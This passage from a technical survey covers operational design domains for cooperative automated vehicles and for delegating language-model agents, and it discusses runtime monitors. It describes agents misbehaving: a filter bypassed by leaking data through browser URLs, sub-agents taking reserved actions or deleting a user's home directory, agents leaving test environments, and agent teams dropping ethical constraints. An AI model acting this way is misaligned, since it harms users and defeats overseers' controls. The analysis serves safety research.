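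| C: agreement seeking | Proposals for a joint manoeuvre | A cooperative lane change or merge |
| D: prescriptive | Instructions that the receiver follows | A variable speed limit; an order to let an ambulance pass |

Each class of cooperation makes a vehicle depend on others in a different way. Suppose an automated car is about to join a motorway in front of an automated lorry. If the lorry shares its status, the car can plan the merge before it has a clear view, but the plan is only as accurate as the lorry's positioning. If the lorry also shares its intention to stay at 80 km/h, the car depends on the lorry being able to hold that speed. If the two agree that the lorry will open a gap, both have to stay within their ODDs until the merge is over. If rain forces the lorry out of its ODD during the merge, the car loses the gap, even if its own ODD includes rain.

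The sender of an instruction decides what the receiver should do, but the receiver still has to be able to do it. For example, a traffic centre might direct all vehicles onto the hard shoulder to pass an accident. A car whose ODD excludes hard shoulders would then have to stop or hand over to a driver.

Kulmala assigns most information about ODD conditions to class A, non-binding traffic advice to class B and binding traffic measures to class D. The European Union wants projects to move beyond information services to automated actions. This requires agreement seeking, according to a 2023 funding topic on CORDIS, the EU's portal for research projects.

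### What a car cannot sense for itself

A car can tell whether it is inside its ODD only if it knows the current value of every attribute. Its own sensors can measure some of these, such as the lane markings just ahead and the distance to nearby vehicles. Kulmala lists others that the sensors cannot detect directly: accidents and fog beyond the line of sight, planned roadworks, and freezing road surfaces that cause black ice.

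Kulmala worked on TM4CAD, a research project for Europe's national road authorities that ran from 2021 to 2023. The project proposed distributed ODD awareness, in which a car combines its own measurements with information from roadside equipment, traffic centres and commercial services. For example, a weather station can measure visibility in a fog bank and send the value to approaching cars. Each car then compares the value with its own ODD and decides whether it can keep driving itself, and the traffic centre does not switch automation on or off.

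The weather station gives the car better information about current conditions, so the car can react earlier, but it doesn't make the car any better at driving in fog. A roadside sensor that detects a broken-down vehicle inside the fog bank supplies an ability the car lacks, and only this kind of support can enlarge the competence region.

Developers had reservations about relying on information from outside the vehicle. Kulmala, Kotilainen and colleagues (2023), in *Information exchange between traffic management centres and automated vehicles*, surveyed developers of automated driving systems and received eight responses. For every attribute, at least half agreed with the project's view of its importance. But one respondent gave more than 90% of the attributes a low priority, possibly because developers can't count on the quality of outside information. If it contributes to a crash, the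 developer is still responsible. Some developers would use it as a second check within the range of the car's sensors, but would use it to extend the ODD beyond that range only if they were convinced it was reliable.

Road operators are cautious too. C-Roads, a European platform for harmonising traffic messages, has designed a service in which operators advise vehicles on suitable levels of automation. Vreeswijk, Khastgir and colleagues (2023) report in *Implementation aspects of Distributed ODD attribute Value Awareness* that C-Roads attaches a disclaimer saying this advice does not guarantee safe operation. A developer who extends an ODD based on roadside information therefore takes on a risk that the road operator declines to share. Kulmala and colleagues expect cars to rely entirely on their own sensors in the near term and on a mixture of sources later.

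### Late, inaccurate and missing information

There are fewer options when the warning is shorter. Before departure, a fleet operator can choose another route, delay the trip or send a vehicle with a more suitable ODD. During the trip, the car can take a detour, switch to a slower mode or give its driver several warnings. With only a few seconds left, a driverless car may only be able to stop.

Traffic centres have often needed about ten minutes to register an event, and they have usually located it only to a stretch between two junctions, which means an accuracy of 0.5 to 10 km. At 110 km/h, a car covers 18 km in ten minutes. Kulmala and colleagues recommend much stricter targets for around 2035, when they expect enough connected vehicles on the roads to supply the data themselves:

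| | Traffic jam | Bad weather | Roadworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to register an event | 2 minutes | 5 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Location accuracy | 10 m | 100 m | 10 m (10 cm for a recommended path) |
| Events missed | 4% | 5% | 2% |
| Published events that are correct | 96% | 92% | 99% |

The time limits need to hold in only 95% of cases. Even when the system meets them, a car can travel 9 km before the traffic centre registers a new fog bank. Vreeswijk and colleagues, writing for the same project, require updates to arrive faster than the attribute changes, and they estimate that visibility can change significantly in about a minute. A five-minute target is too slow by the project's own reasoning, unless the car can measure the fog some other way.

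A false fog warning leads to a detour or an unnecessary handover. If a warning is missed, the car keeps driving as if it were within its ODD until its own sensors detect the fog, when it has only seconds to react.

Vreeswijk and colleagues conclude that the car cannot operate if a value is missing and the car can't measure it itself. If a developer makes a roadside service a condition of the ODD, a breakdown of that service can therefore take the car outside its ODD. The recommended availability of 99% allows 88 hours of outage a year, not counting short maintenance breaks at quiet times.

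### How domains combine

Whether cooperation widens or narrows a domain depends on how the partners divide the work. Let $K_i(f)$ be the set of conditions in which member $i$ can perform function $f$, such as detecting obstacles or braking. A member that works alone needs every function, so its domain is

$$D_i = \bigcap_f K_i(f)$$

In a platoon, a group of vehicles that follow each other closely, every vehicle has to drive properly. The joint domain is then at most the intersection of the individual ones:

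$$D_{\text{joint}} \subseteq D_1 \cap D_2 \cap \dots \cap D_n$$

If one lorry can handle 10 mm of rain per hour and another only 5, a platoon containing both is limited to 5. Its domain may be even smaller, because driving close together also requires a radio link and well-matched brakes.

The result is different if the members can fill in for each other. When one capable member is enough for each function, and the others can use its results, the joint domain becomes

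$$D_{\text{joint}} = \bigcap_f \bigcup_i K_i(f)$$

as long as the link between them works. It contains every condition that any member can handle alone, and sometimes conditions that none of them can. A roadside sensor can't drive at all, so its own driving domain is empty, but it may detect obstacles that a car's sensors miss.

*Vehicle-to-Everything Cooperative Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2023), a survey, describes real systems of this kind. The Ko-PER project combined sensors on vehicles and at junctions to detect hidden road users. Another project, led by the University of Sydney with the company Cohda Wireless, demonstrated a way to detect pedestrians around corners using messages exchanged by short-range radio.

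Sometimes each partner can perform the whole task, but under different conditions. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (2025) describes a proposal to combine automated driving with remote driving, in which a person controls the vehicle from elsewhere. The automated system drives where the infrastructure is weak, and the remote driver handles complex or ambiguous traffic. Since only one of them drives at a time, the combined domain is the union of their domains. A confusing junction with poor mobile reception still lies outside it. The car also has to anticipate difficult junctions so that it can hand over to the remote driver while the connection is good.

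### A car in fog

An invented example shows how much a roadside sensor can add. Suppose a car brakes at 4 m/s² and needs one second between detecting an obstacle and starting to brake. At a speed of $v$ metres per second, it travels $v$ metres during the delay and $v^2/8$ metres while braking. If the car can see $s$ metres ahead, its highest safe speed satisfies

$$v + \frac{v^2}{8} = s, \quad \text{so} \quad v = -4 + \sqrt{16 + 8s}$$

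In fog, the car's sensors reach 60 m, which allows it to drive at about 66 km/h. A roadside sensor that extends that range to 150 m allows about 111 km/h. The domain then includes a combination of speed and visibility previously outside it, although the car's brakes and software are unchanged.

The braking in this example is rather hard. Vreeswijk and colleagues want a minimal risk manoeuvre to brake at less than 0.4 g (3.9 m/s²), and preferably much more gently, to protect the traffic behind. At 2 m/s², the two speeds drop to 49 and 81 km/h.

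If the link fails at 111 km/h, the car still needs 150 m to stop but sees only 60 m ahead. If a stationary lorry appeared at that distance, the car would hit it at about 97 km/h. The developer therefore has to allow for the failure in advance. One way is to keep the car at or below 66 km/h in such fog, but that gives up the whole benefit of the sensor.

Another option is to rely on the last message for the stretch of road it covered. If that message reported 150 m of clear road and the car starts braking within a second, it slows to 66 km/h after about 108 m, still within the clear stretch. From there its own sensors are sufficient. If the car waits an extra second without a message before braking, the total delay is two seconds and the highest safe speed falls to 99 km/h. With two extra seconds, it falls to 89 km/h. The calculation also assumes that nothing enters the stretch after the last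 message. If another car skids into it, the approaching car won't detect that car until it is 60 m away.

How long the car should wait depends on how often messages get lost. Suppose the sensor sends ten messages a second and losses are independent. If 10% get lost, ten losses in a row, about a second of silence, occur once in 35 years of driving past such sensors. At 30% this happens about every seven hours, and at 50% every three and a half minutes. Real losses tend to cluster, for instance when a lorry blocks the signal, so these intervals are probably too long.

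The accuracy of reported positions also matters. With an error of 100 m, the project's target for weather information, an obstacle reported at 150 m could be only 50 m away, which is within the range of the car's own sensors. A sensor that supports braking needs an accuracy closer to the 10 m target for traffic jams, and the car would still have to treat an obstacle reported at 150 m as if it were at 140 m. The recommended data transfer limit of 100 milliseconds is easier to accommodate, since a car at 111 km/h travels only 3 m in that time.

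### Transition areas

A roadside sensor may serve dozens of cars, and if it fails in fog, they all have to slow down together. Roadworks can have a similar effect even when no equipment fails. *Cooperative Automated Driving for managing Transition Areas and the Operational Design Domain* (Vreeswijk, Wijbenga and Schindler, 2020) uses the term "transition areas" for places where automated vehicles reach the end of their ODDs. There, vehicles hand over to their drivers or carry out minimal risk manoeuvres.

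The paper comes from TransAID, an EU project that developed ways for traffic centres to manage such areas. The first aim is to prevent handovers. The centre can send cars a detailed path through the roadworks, advise them on speed, distance and lane, or separate automated vehicles from others. If a car has to stop anyway, the centre can guide it to a safe place. If many handovers are unavoidable, it can schedule them for different times and places along the road.

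*Meta-analysis of the results* (Wijbenga, 2020) reports that handovers in TransAID's traffic simulations did not disrupt traffic much unless the cars increased their distance from the vehicle in front while preparing for them. Disruption became much worse when many handovers took place close together and when the share of automated vehicles grew. Cars that stopped in their lane could also disrupt traffic considerably. In every case studied, roadside advice could reduce the number of minimal risk manoeuvres. Traffic safety, efficiency and emissions improved or stayed about the same in all but one case. Safety and efficiency often conflicted, so a road authority would have to choose which to put first.

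The project first simulated these measures with ideal communication, then with a realistic model of the radio link. The results were very similar, even with heavier traffic and therefore more messages. TransAID nevertheless concluded that traffic management has to allow for sporadic message losses. The simulations are good evidence that the radio link is adequate for advice about lanes and speeds well before roadworks, where a message can usually arrive a few seconds late without much harm. This evidence doesn't extend to the car in the fog, which can't wait that long for a message.

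TransAID also tested its measures with real automated vehicles on two test tracks in Germany and on public roads in the Netherlands. The measures worked, but they were still prototypes. The simulations were also limited, because the researchers had very little real data to calibrate their models of automated vehicles.

Some of the same people later judged the worst case unlikely. In the TM4CAD report, Vreeswijk and colleagues argue that each manufacturer's system has different limits, so it is "highly improbable" that many vehicles will try to stop at the same time and place. Fog that stops a car with only cameras may not stop one that also has radar. This argument is reasonable for vehicles that rely on their own equipment. But cars from one manufacturer with the same software version share the same limits, and cars that extend their domains through the same roadside sensor all lose the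 extension when it fails. The argument therefore weakens as vehicles depend more on shared support.

### Roadworks, tunnels and accident sites

Roadworks are a good test for infrastructure support because they upset assumptions of a typical motorway ODD by changing lane markings, adding unusual signs and making traffic flow unevenly. The EU project iEXODDUS, which runs from December 2024 to November 2027, aims to let automated vehicles cross Europe without gaps in their ODDs. According to ika's *iEXODDUS*, a project page by the automotive engineering institute at RWTH Aachen University, the project will demonstrate highly automated driving on motorways, with solutions for roadworks, tunnels and accident sites. The institute is collecting traffic data with roadside sensors and turning them into a digital twin, a virtual copy of the traffic and its surroundings.

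The project has so far produced data and analysis but has not demonstrated that roadside support extends an ODD. In April 2026 it released a review of public datasets for difficult driving situations. Connected Automated Driving's *Overview of datasets for challenging automated driving scenarios* (2026) reports that the review found data recorded only from the vehicle are no longer sufficient for the most difficult safety-critical cases, and that it called for better use of infrastructure data and simulated scenarios.

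*WorkIng* (Xie, Rößle and colleagues, 2026) presents a more concrete result, a dataset from researchers at a partner university in Ingolstadt and the Technical University of Munich. They drove a car with six cameras, a laser scanner and precise satellite positioning through 6 to 7 km of motorway roadworks, where one carriageway was closed and all traffic had to cross to the other. They recorded 19.3 km by day and 12.7 km by night, and marked more than 227,000 positions of vehicles, barriers and other objects. They also built 24 simulated scenarios that can follow the sign and marking rules of six countries or regions, since a car that copes with yellow temporary lines in Germany may meet orange ones elsewhere.

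Among detection systems trained only on real recordings, those using the laser scanner performed best at night. Adding simulated scenes improved every type of detection system tested, especially those that depend on cameras, but real data remained the most important factor. Better detection could extend what a car handles by itself, but all the sensors were on the car, so the work doesn't test what roadside support would add. The training and test recordings also came from the same construction site, so the results for real roads are a weak guide to performance at other sites.

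Another European project, AUGMENTED CCAM, covered 13 use cases with simulations and demonstrations at seven physical test sites in France, Spain and Latvia, according to CCAM, the European partnership for connected and automated mobility. One use case was infrastructure support for vehicles carrying out minimal risk manoeuvres. CCAM says the results confirm that infrastructure plays a critical role, but a successful demonstration doesn't establish how far an ODD can safely be extended, or how the vehicles would cope if the support failed.

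### When the partners learn or receive updates

A partner's abilities can also change. If the road operator updates the roadside sensor, its range in the fog might fall from 150 m to 120 m because the new version is worse at detecting dark vehicles. The link would still work, and every message would arrive on time. But a car that continued at 111 km/h would need 150 m to stop, so it would hit a stationary vehicle at about 56 km/h. To stop within 120 m, it would have to slow to 98 km/h. Tests of the car's own software would not reveal the problem.

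A certificate for the car's neural network, like those described in the previous section, might not help either, because a partner's update can change the data the network receives.

A car that learns online could also come to depend too much on a roadside sensor. After months of driving past a reliable one, it might learn to give less weight to faint signals from its own radar because the roadside message always arrives first. If the car's own range in fog fell from 60 m to 50 m, its safe speed without the link would fall from 66 km/h to 59. The fallback would then be unsafe, even though the combined system appeared to work perfectly. None of the projects above tested this, but the loss could occur in the same way as the forgetting in CORAL, the sorting robot. Developers would have to test the car regularly with the link switched off to check for it.

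Testing every combination soon becomes expensive. Ten versions of car software and six versions of a roadside sensor make sixty pairs, and each new sensor version adds ten more. Kulmala and colleagues propose that road operators and developers agree beforehand on which attributes the infrastructure will supply and at what quality. If the agreement also required notice of updates, developers could retest only the pairs in which a promised value had changed.

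Partners could also exchange their limits during a drive. *System and ODD descriptions and their consequences for Vehicle Safety and Automated Mobility* (Kuhn, Thonhofer and colleagues, 2024) treats the ODD as a language for describing what systems can do and as a basis for cooperative operation. A roadside sensor could include its current range in every message, so that if the range fell from 150 m to 120 m, the car could calculate its speed from the shorter distance. But this range would be a declaration, like any ODD, and the messages would still give 150 m if nobody had noticed the loss. The car could catch some of these errors by checking whether each obstacle that comes within its own 60 m range had appeared in earlier messages.

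## How delegation between software agents changes what they can do

### The domain of a language-model agent

Without tools, a language-model agent can only produce text. Whether it can delete a file, pay an invoice or book a flight depends on which programs it can call and which other agents will help. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls the surrounding files, terminals, browsers and applications the agent's workspace. An agent's operational design domain (ODD) therefore has to specify which tools it may use and which other agents it may ask for help, just as a car's specifies roads and weather.

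According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), existing products already let people set some of these limits for tools, files, networks and credentials. For example, OpenAI's coding agent Codex starts with network access off, and Anthropic's Claude Code can restrict an agent to a list of permitted hosts. Users can also write limits in plain language in an instruction file, but those limits only work if the model follows them.

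Most of these limits concern permission rather than ability. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) proposes an ODD for agents that covers what is legitimate as well as physically feasible. For instance, a robot may be able to cross a crowded hospital corridor, but hospital policy may bar it from doing so at certain hours. Unlike a car that stops at the limit of its ODD, an agent that is competent beyond its ODD is a hazard because it may carry on and complete a task nobody authorised.

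A list of permitted tools describes an agent's operational design domain only crudely. Wei and Xiong point out in *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) that permission to send mail does not specify which mail. They propose defining an agent's authority for each task by its effects: what it reads, what it discloses and to whom, what it changes and how much it spends. A tool's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same, much as an update can shorten a roadside sensor's range, so somebody has to recheck the description of its effects after each new version. Wei and Xiong specify this model in detail but have not measured how it performs in operation.

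### The two-boundary model

McCann (2026), in *The Two Boundaries*, describes the problem with two sets. Let $E$ contain every effect that a system can produce, such as sending an email or changing a database, and let $G$ contain every effect that its rules cover. A rule covers an effect if the system checks the effect against it, whether the answer is yes or no. There are three regions:

- $E \cap G$: effects that the system can produce and the rules cover.
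- $E \setminus G$: effects that the system can produce but no rule covers. This is where the risk lies.
- $G \setminus E$: rules about effects that the system cannot produce. McCann calls this region "theater", because such rules can give a false sense of coverage.

The software determines $E$, so a new tool enlarges it at once. $G$ consists of rules written by people, often on another team and another schedule, and it grows only when somebody writes a rule for that tool.

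Combining tools can create a gap in safeguards even if none of the tools is new. In McCann's example, an agent can send email, query a database and browse the web, and a filter checks its outgoing email for sensitive information. The filter doesn't check the browser, so the agent can send out a query result by putting it in a web address and opening that address. Three tools form six ordered pairs and twenty form 380, so there are soon too many combinations to review by hand.

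Agents also take many actions per task, so small gaps in the rules add up. If each action has an independent 1% chance of not being covered by the rules, the chance that at least one of 100 actions is uncovered is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%. This is only a rough guide, because real actions aren't independent and an uncovered action may be harmless. In 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that agents had left their test environments.

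### Whether the gap is unavoidable

McCann claims that the gap is structural, meaning that better engineering of the usual kind cannot close it. The argument rests on Rice's theorem (1953), which covers any property that depends on what a program does and that only some programs have. No algorithm can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether the program has that property.

No algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will ever email customer records. A program could run a calculation and email the records only if the calculation finishes. A checker that classified all programs of this kind correctly could also determine whether any given calculation finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

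The theorem is correct but too weak to prove McCann's claim. It shows that no checker can be right about every program, but a cautious checker could still reject every program it can't verify. That would block some harmless programs but let no forbidden one through. The theorem also assumes unrestricted programs, as McCann acknowledges, and an agent limited to a few tools with fixed inputs may be simple enough to analyse. The browser example doesn't depend on the theorem, since the developers left the browser's traffic out of the filter. So the gap is unavoidable only if agents may run arbitrary code, safety depends on predicting what that code will do, and developers are unwilling to block any harmless programs.

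McCann proposes letting programs compute anything but only request effects, which a single gate carries out or refuses. This avoids having to predict what a program will do, because checking whether it has permission to send email is easy however complicated the program is. Every effect passes through the gate, so $E$ and $G$ are equal. The gate added no noticeable delay in McCann's measurements, but most existing agent frameworks would need rebuilding. McCann also stresses that the gate enforces a bad rule just as reliably as a good one. In particular, a gate that checks each request separately can approve two requests that do harm together.

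### A database agent and an email agent

Suppose a company has two agents. One can read the customer database and send messages to other agents, but cannot communicate outside the company. The other can send email to anyone but cannot open the database. Neither can send customer records outside the company by itself.

An employee asks the database agent to notify a customer of a late delivery. The database agent copies the customer's whole record into a message to the email agent, to provide context. The email agent pastes the record into an email and sends it to the wrong address. The record has left the company, although each agent used only its own permissions. A car and a roadside sensor can also do more together than either can alone, but that extra ability is intended.

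Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves the general result. Let $u_1$ be the ability to read records, $u_2$ the ability to send email and $f$ the forbidden disclosure, which requires both. The closure $\text{cl}(A)$ contains everything that a system can reach if it starts with the abilities in $A$:

$$\text{cl}(\{u_1\}) = \{u_1\}, \quad \text{cl}(\{u_2\}) = \{u_2\}, \quad \text{cl}(\{u_1, u_2\}) = \{u_1, u_2, f\}$$

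Testing each agent separately would therefore miss $f$. Such combinations are common. Spera examined 900 recorded tool-use sequences, and 42.6% contained a step that needed several abilities at once. These were ordinary tasks, so the figure doesn't measure how often combinations are dangerous.

If the list of abilities and the rules for combining them are known, a program can compute the closure quickly. This also limits McCann's claim, since a company with a fixed set of tools can check them together. But the program finds only the combinations that somebody has entered. It would also flag every team that can both read records and send email, even one that never combines the two.

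Agents tend to pass on more data than the task requires. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested five language models in 1,000 scenarios in health care, finance, law and business. In one workflow, a scheduling agent sent the user an appointment confirmation that disclosed nothing unnecessary, but sent another agent the patient's complete medical record. Teams of agents included unneeded private data in their final answers in 27.2% of runs, compared with 43.2% for single agents, but messages between agents contained such data in 68.8% of runs. A company that checks only final answers would therefore conclude that teams are safer. Most of these messages stayed inside the system, so the benchmark measures the opportunity for disclosure rather than actual disclosures. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also now old.

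### Keeping a delegate within its delegator's permissions

Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, proposes two rules for such teams. The work is purely theoretical. When agent $i$ delegates to agent $j$, everything that $j$ is allowed to do must lie within what $i$ granted:

$$B_j \subseteq B_{i \to j}$$

Authority can therefore shrink along a chain of delegation but never grow. When several parties set hard limits, the allowed set is the intersection of what each of them permits:

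$$B_{\text{allowed}} = \bigcap_p B_p$$

If the user allows email to customers and suppliers, and the company allows email to customers and staff, the agent may email only customers.

The rules help most when a delegate has far more access than its task requires. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2026) recounts a case from July 2026 in which a user asked Codex to clean up one project directory and a sub-agent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI traced the deletion to full access to the file system, which the request had not authorised. If the sub-agent's permissions had covered only the project directory, the same mistake would have destroyed much less.

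In the database example, the first agent has no permission to send email, so it cannot pass that permission on, and the email agent may not send anything on its behalf. The record stays inside the company, but the customer doesn't hear about the late delivery. Companies use specialised agents so that one can do what another cannot, and the rule blocks this whenever the delegating agent lacks the permission.

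The company could put a supervising agent with both permissions above the other two. The supervisor would grant the database agent permission to read and the email agent permission to send, which satisfies Ferreira's first rule. But the leak would then be possible again, because the database agent could message the email agent without delegating anything to it. The email agent's authority would come from the supervisor, so the database agent's limits wouldn't apply to it.

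In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that uses its legitimate permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. Wei and Xiong expect the problem to spread as agents from different owners work together. In A2A, a protocol for communication between such agents, a signed card establishes who an agent claims to be, but it doesn't limit the authority that other agents pass to it. Limits on individual agents also don't limit the team as a whole. Two agents that may each make one purchase can together buy two items, and *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) shows that a chain of agents can leak much more private information than one would expect from the limit on any one of them.

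*DelegateGuard* (2026) attaches limits to the data as well. Each grant specifies a purpose, kinds of data, operations, destinations and how many more times agents may delegate, and a delegate's grant may not exceed the original in any of these. In one example, an agent may send confidential contract data to the user and to internal systems. When it tries to add an outside web address to a helper's destinations, the system rejects the grant before the helper starts work.

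If customer records had an "internal only" label, the email agent could still announce a delay but could not send the record. But the label has to stay with the information when one agent passes it to another. When the database agent rewrites a record in its own words, the system must determine whether the new text gets the label too. If it labels everything the agent writes after reading a record, the note about the delivery also becomes internal, and the email agent again cannot announce the delay.

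Several proposals call for authority to narrow at every step of delegation. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes this as an intuition shared by a few early sources, not a settled consensus.

### A test of two safeguards

Xu and colleagues tested how well agents keep to a user's limits when work is delegated. They wrote 600 office tasks in which the user asks for some work and requires approval for other actions. In one task, agents have to check supplier payments and prepare a batch, but they may not issue any payment, even though the payment tool is available. Nobody attacks the system, so any violation comes from the agents' ordinary attempts to finish the job.

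A single agent carried out reserved actions in at most 1% of tasks. Networks of equal agents did so in 0.7% and finished the required work in 86.1%. Trees of supervisors and workers finished the required work in 97.1% of tasks but carried out reserved actions in 11.7%. That rate rose from 2.7% with one level of supervisors to 19.8% with three. A restriction can get weaker or disappear each time an agent restates the task for the next one. The deeper trees also contained more agents, so depth may not be the only cause.

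The researchers then tried two safeguards. In the first, a policy travels down the chain with the task and can only become narrower, as in Ferreira's rule. This blocked up to 54.5% of the tool calls the work required, and task completion fell by up to 36.3 percentage points. In the second, a monitor compares each call with the user's original request before the call takes effect. This reduced unauthorised actions in all six model configurations, while task completion fell by only 1.6 points overall.

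The experiment tested only one way of narrowing permissions, but a loss of this size is a strong reason not to rely on narrowing alone. Checking against the original request also suits the database example better. The email agent would be allowed to announce the delay because the employee asked for that, and the check would apply even when the agent acts on its own authority. But the monitor needs access to the original request, and an agent that belongs to another company may never receive it.

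### Fixed roles, changing roles and learning

The trees in this experiment kept their shape during a task. Other teams may reorganise themselves while they work. In an opinion column, Alglave (2026), in *I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done*, distinguishes two kinds of system:

| | Bounded | Governable adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| What agents may see, which tools they may use, when they must stop | Fixed in advance | Set by rules, and may change within them |
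| Roles | Fixed | May change by explicit delegation |
| An agent that carries out tasks | Always does only that | May start to direct other agents |

Suppose a customer writes in Portuguese and the company's agents cannot translate. In a bounded team, the email agent has to stop or ask a person, while in an adaptive team it may recruit a translation agent, as long as the rules allow this and it grants the new permissions openly. The adaptive team can handle more situations, but it may also end up in untested arrangements. Recruiting a helper also adds a level to the team, and extra levels were associated with more violations in Xu and colleagues' trees.

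*Bounded Agents* (2026) shows how a fixed role can limit a chain of agents. Each agent may do only what both the previous agent's scope and its own role allow. The surrounding software calculates this scope, so an agent cannot widen it by misreading its instructions. A separate budget limits the chain's length, the number of irreversible effects and the combining of domains, the last of which is the danger in the database example. Alglave considers even bounded systems hard to control today, because language models can disregard instructions and have trouble telling them apart from other text.

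Learning can also change an agent's limits. Ferreira's framework allows learning to change how an agent works, but the agent's authority, power to delegate and hard limits may change only with explicit approval. Two non-learning components enforce the limits. One controls what the agent may perceive, and the other controls what it may do.

The rule keeps the permissions fixed, but their effects can still change. The database agent might learn that longer messages lead to fewer questions from other agents, and start to include whole records. A disclosure is then more likely, even though the agent's permission to send messages hasn't changed. Ferreira also wants each update to stay within approved bounds and be reversible where possible, but gives no procedure for detecting a change like this one.

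### Teams compared with single agents

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu et al., 2026) compares single agents with teams built from the same model on the same 12 tasks. Ten were consulting jobs based on US enforcement actions, such as raising a regional bank's profits. The other two were programming jobs. One was a news recommender for a collection in which false stories attract more views, and the other was a treatment policy for patients with possible sepsis, in which treatment costs eight times as much as discharge.

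With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on business goals and worse on ethics. Ethics meant following the developer's published principles in the consulting jobs, and avoiding misinformation or missed sepsis cases in the programming jobs. Single agents refused more often, but refusals explained only about 22% of the gap in the consulting jobs. Managers split the work into narrow parts, and constraints they left out of the instructions tended to disappear. Some agents raised concerns, but their colleagues ignored the concerns and then stopped emailing those agents.

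The newer Claude Opus 4.5 nearly closed the gap in two settings. The table gives the difference between a team's ethics score and a single agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 |
| News recommendation | −0.142 | −0.142 |

GPT models showed no consistent gap, so the effect depends on both the model and the task. Results for one team are therefore weak evidence about another.

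Some teams of agents correct mistakes. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) passed answers along chains of three agents, and a score for factual errors fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last. These results differ from those of Shen and colleagues, perhaps because each agent in such a chain can revise the previous answer, whereas a worker under a supervisor may see only its own part of the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared single agents with four types of team in 260 configurations, and also found that performance depends on whether the form of coordination suits the task.

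Voting is a simple form of coordination. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, had three models read official web pages about chemicals and list the hazard statements, with a majority vote on each statement. They used nine substances and ran each one ten times per model. On the seven substances with more than one statement, the results were:

| | Failures |
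|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 70 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 7 of 69 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 70 |
| Majority vote | 1 of 70 |

The vote protected against the weaker models but did no better than the best one. With so few substances, the evidence cannot separate the two. The program that counts the votes can fail too. If it fails with probability $\theta_V$, and at least two models fail with probability $\Phi$, the researchers estimate the team's failure probability as

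$$\theta_{\text{sys}} = \theta_V + (1 - \theta_V)\,\Phi$$

If the voting program fails 5% of the time, the team will fail at least 5% of the time, however many models it has. At that rate, the team would lose most of its advantage over Gemini-2.5-Flash.

Tunctürk and colleagues also assumed, without measuring actual use, that 80% of requests would concern substances with several hazard statements. All the observed failures involved such substances, so a laboratory with a different mix of requests would have to recalculate the team's reliability.

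## How a system detects that it is leaving its domain

Learning, cooperation and delegation can all change what a system can handle while its written ODD stays the same. To switch to a fallback in time, the system needs a monitor that detects when it has moved outside its limits. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of monitor. The first checks named conditions against the ODD, the second compares inputs with the training data, and the third looks for signs that the system is making an error.

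They set up all three for a neural network that finds the runway in camera images during a landing. Its ODD requires clear daylight, a fully visible runway with the usual markings, and an aircraft inside a "landing cone". To be in the cone, the aircraft must be 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, and within 4 degrees of the centre line. Roll, pitch and yaw have limits too.

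### Comparing named conditions with the ODD

A monitor of named conditions measures each attribute in the ODD and raises an alarm if any value is outside its declared limits. For the runway detector, GPS could supply the aircraft's position, and motion sensors could supply its attitude. A descent path of 3.9 degrees would then trigger an alarm before the network processed the image. Engineers can verify such simple rules, and the alarm identifies which limit the aircraft has crossed.

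If the ODD doesn't list an attribute, such as smoke, the monitor treats all its values as allowed and so misses it. Shakeri calls this a permissive assumption. The ODD can also list an attribute that no sensor measures. The runway detector's ODD requires good weather, but Dario and colleagues could check only the landing cone because their images came with no record of the weather.

Measurement errors also matter near a limit. If the measured descent path can be wrong by 0.1 degrees, the true angle could be 3.85 degrees when the reading is 3.75. Setting the alarm at 3.7 would catch every violation of the upper limit, but it would also reject some valid approaches.

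### Comparing inputs with the training data

The next monitor compares new images with the training images, without a list of conditions. For each training image, Dario and colleagues calculate the brightness, the colour saturation, the amount of edges and the entropy, a measure of how varied the pixels are. They fit a statistical distribution to each property and set cut-offs at its extremes, for example at the outermost 1%. A new image triggers an alarm if any of its four values lies beyond a cut-off. If each check rejects 1% of ordinary images independently of the others, the four together reject 3.9%.

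For their test, the researchers took 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network had not trained on. They added fog, noise, extra brightness or one of two kinds of blur, each at three strengths, which made 33,180 degraded images. The recorded position and attitude stayed the same, so a monitor of the landing cone gives the same result for a clear image and its foggy copy. The input monitor can react to the fog because fog changes the image's brightness and edges.

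But these four properties describe only an image's general appearance, so a lorry parked on the runway might hardly change them. Detecting unusual content takes a more complex monitor, which usually has to itself learn from data.

A monitor that checks one input at a time also misses changes in how often each kind of input occurs. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, define a network's overall error as

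$$G = \sum_x \mathbf{1}[N(x) \neq f(x)] \, O(x)$$

Here $N(x)$ is the network's answer to input $x$, $f(x)$ is the correct answer, and $O(x)$ is the probability that $x$ occurs in operation. The indicator is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Suppose a network is wrong on 1% of ordinary approaches and 20% of steep ones. If steep approaches make up 1% of flights, the overall error is 1.2%. If their share rises to 30%, the overall error rises to 6.7%, although every image still resembles something in the training data. Only a monitor that compares the mix of many recent inputs with the training data could detect this shift.

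### Looking for signs of error

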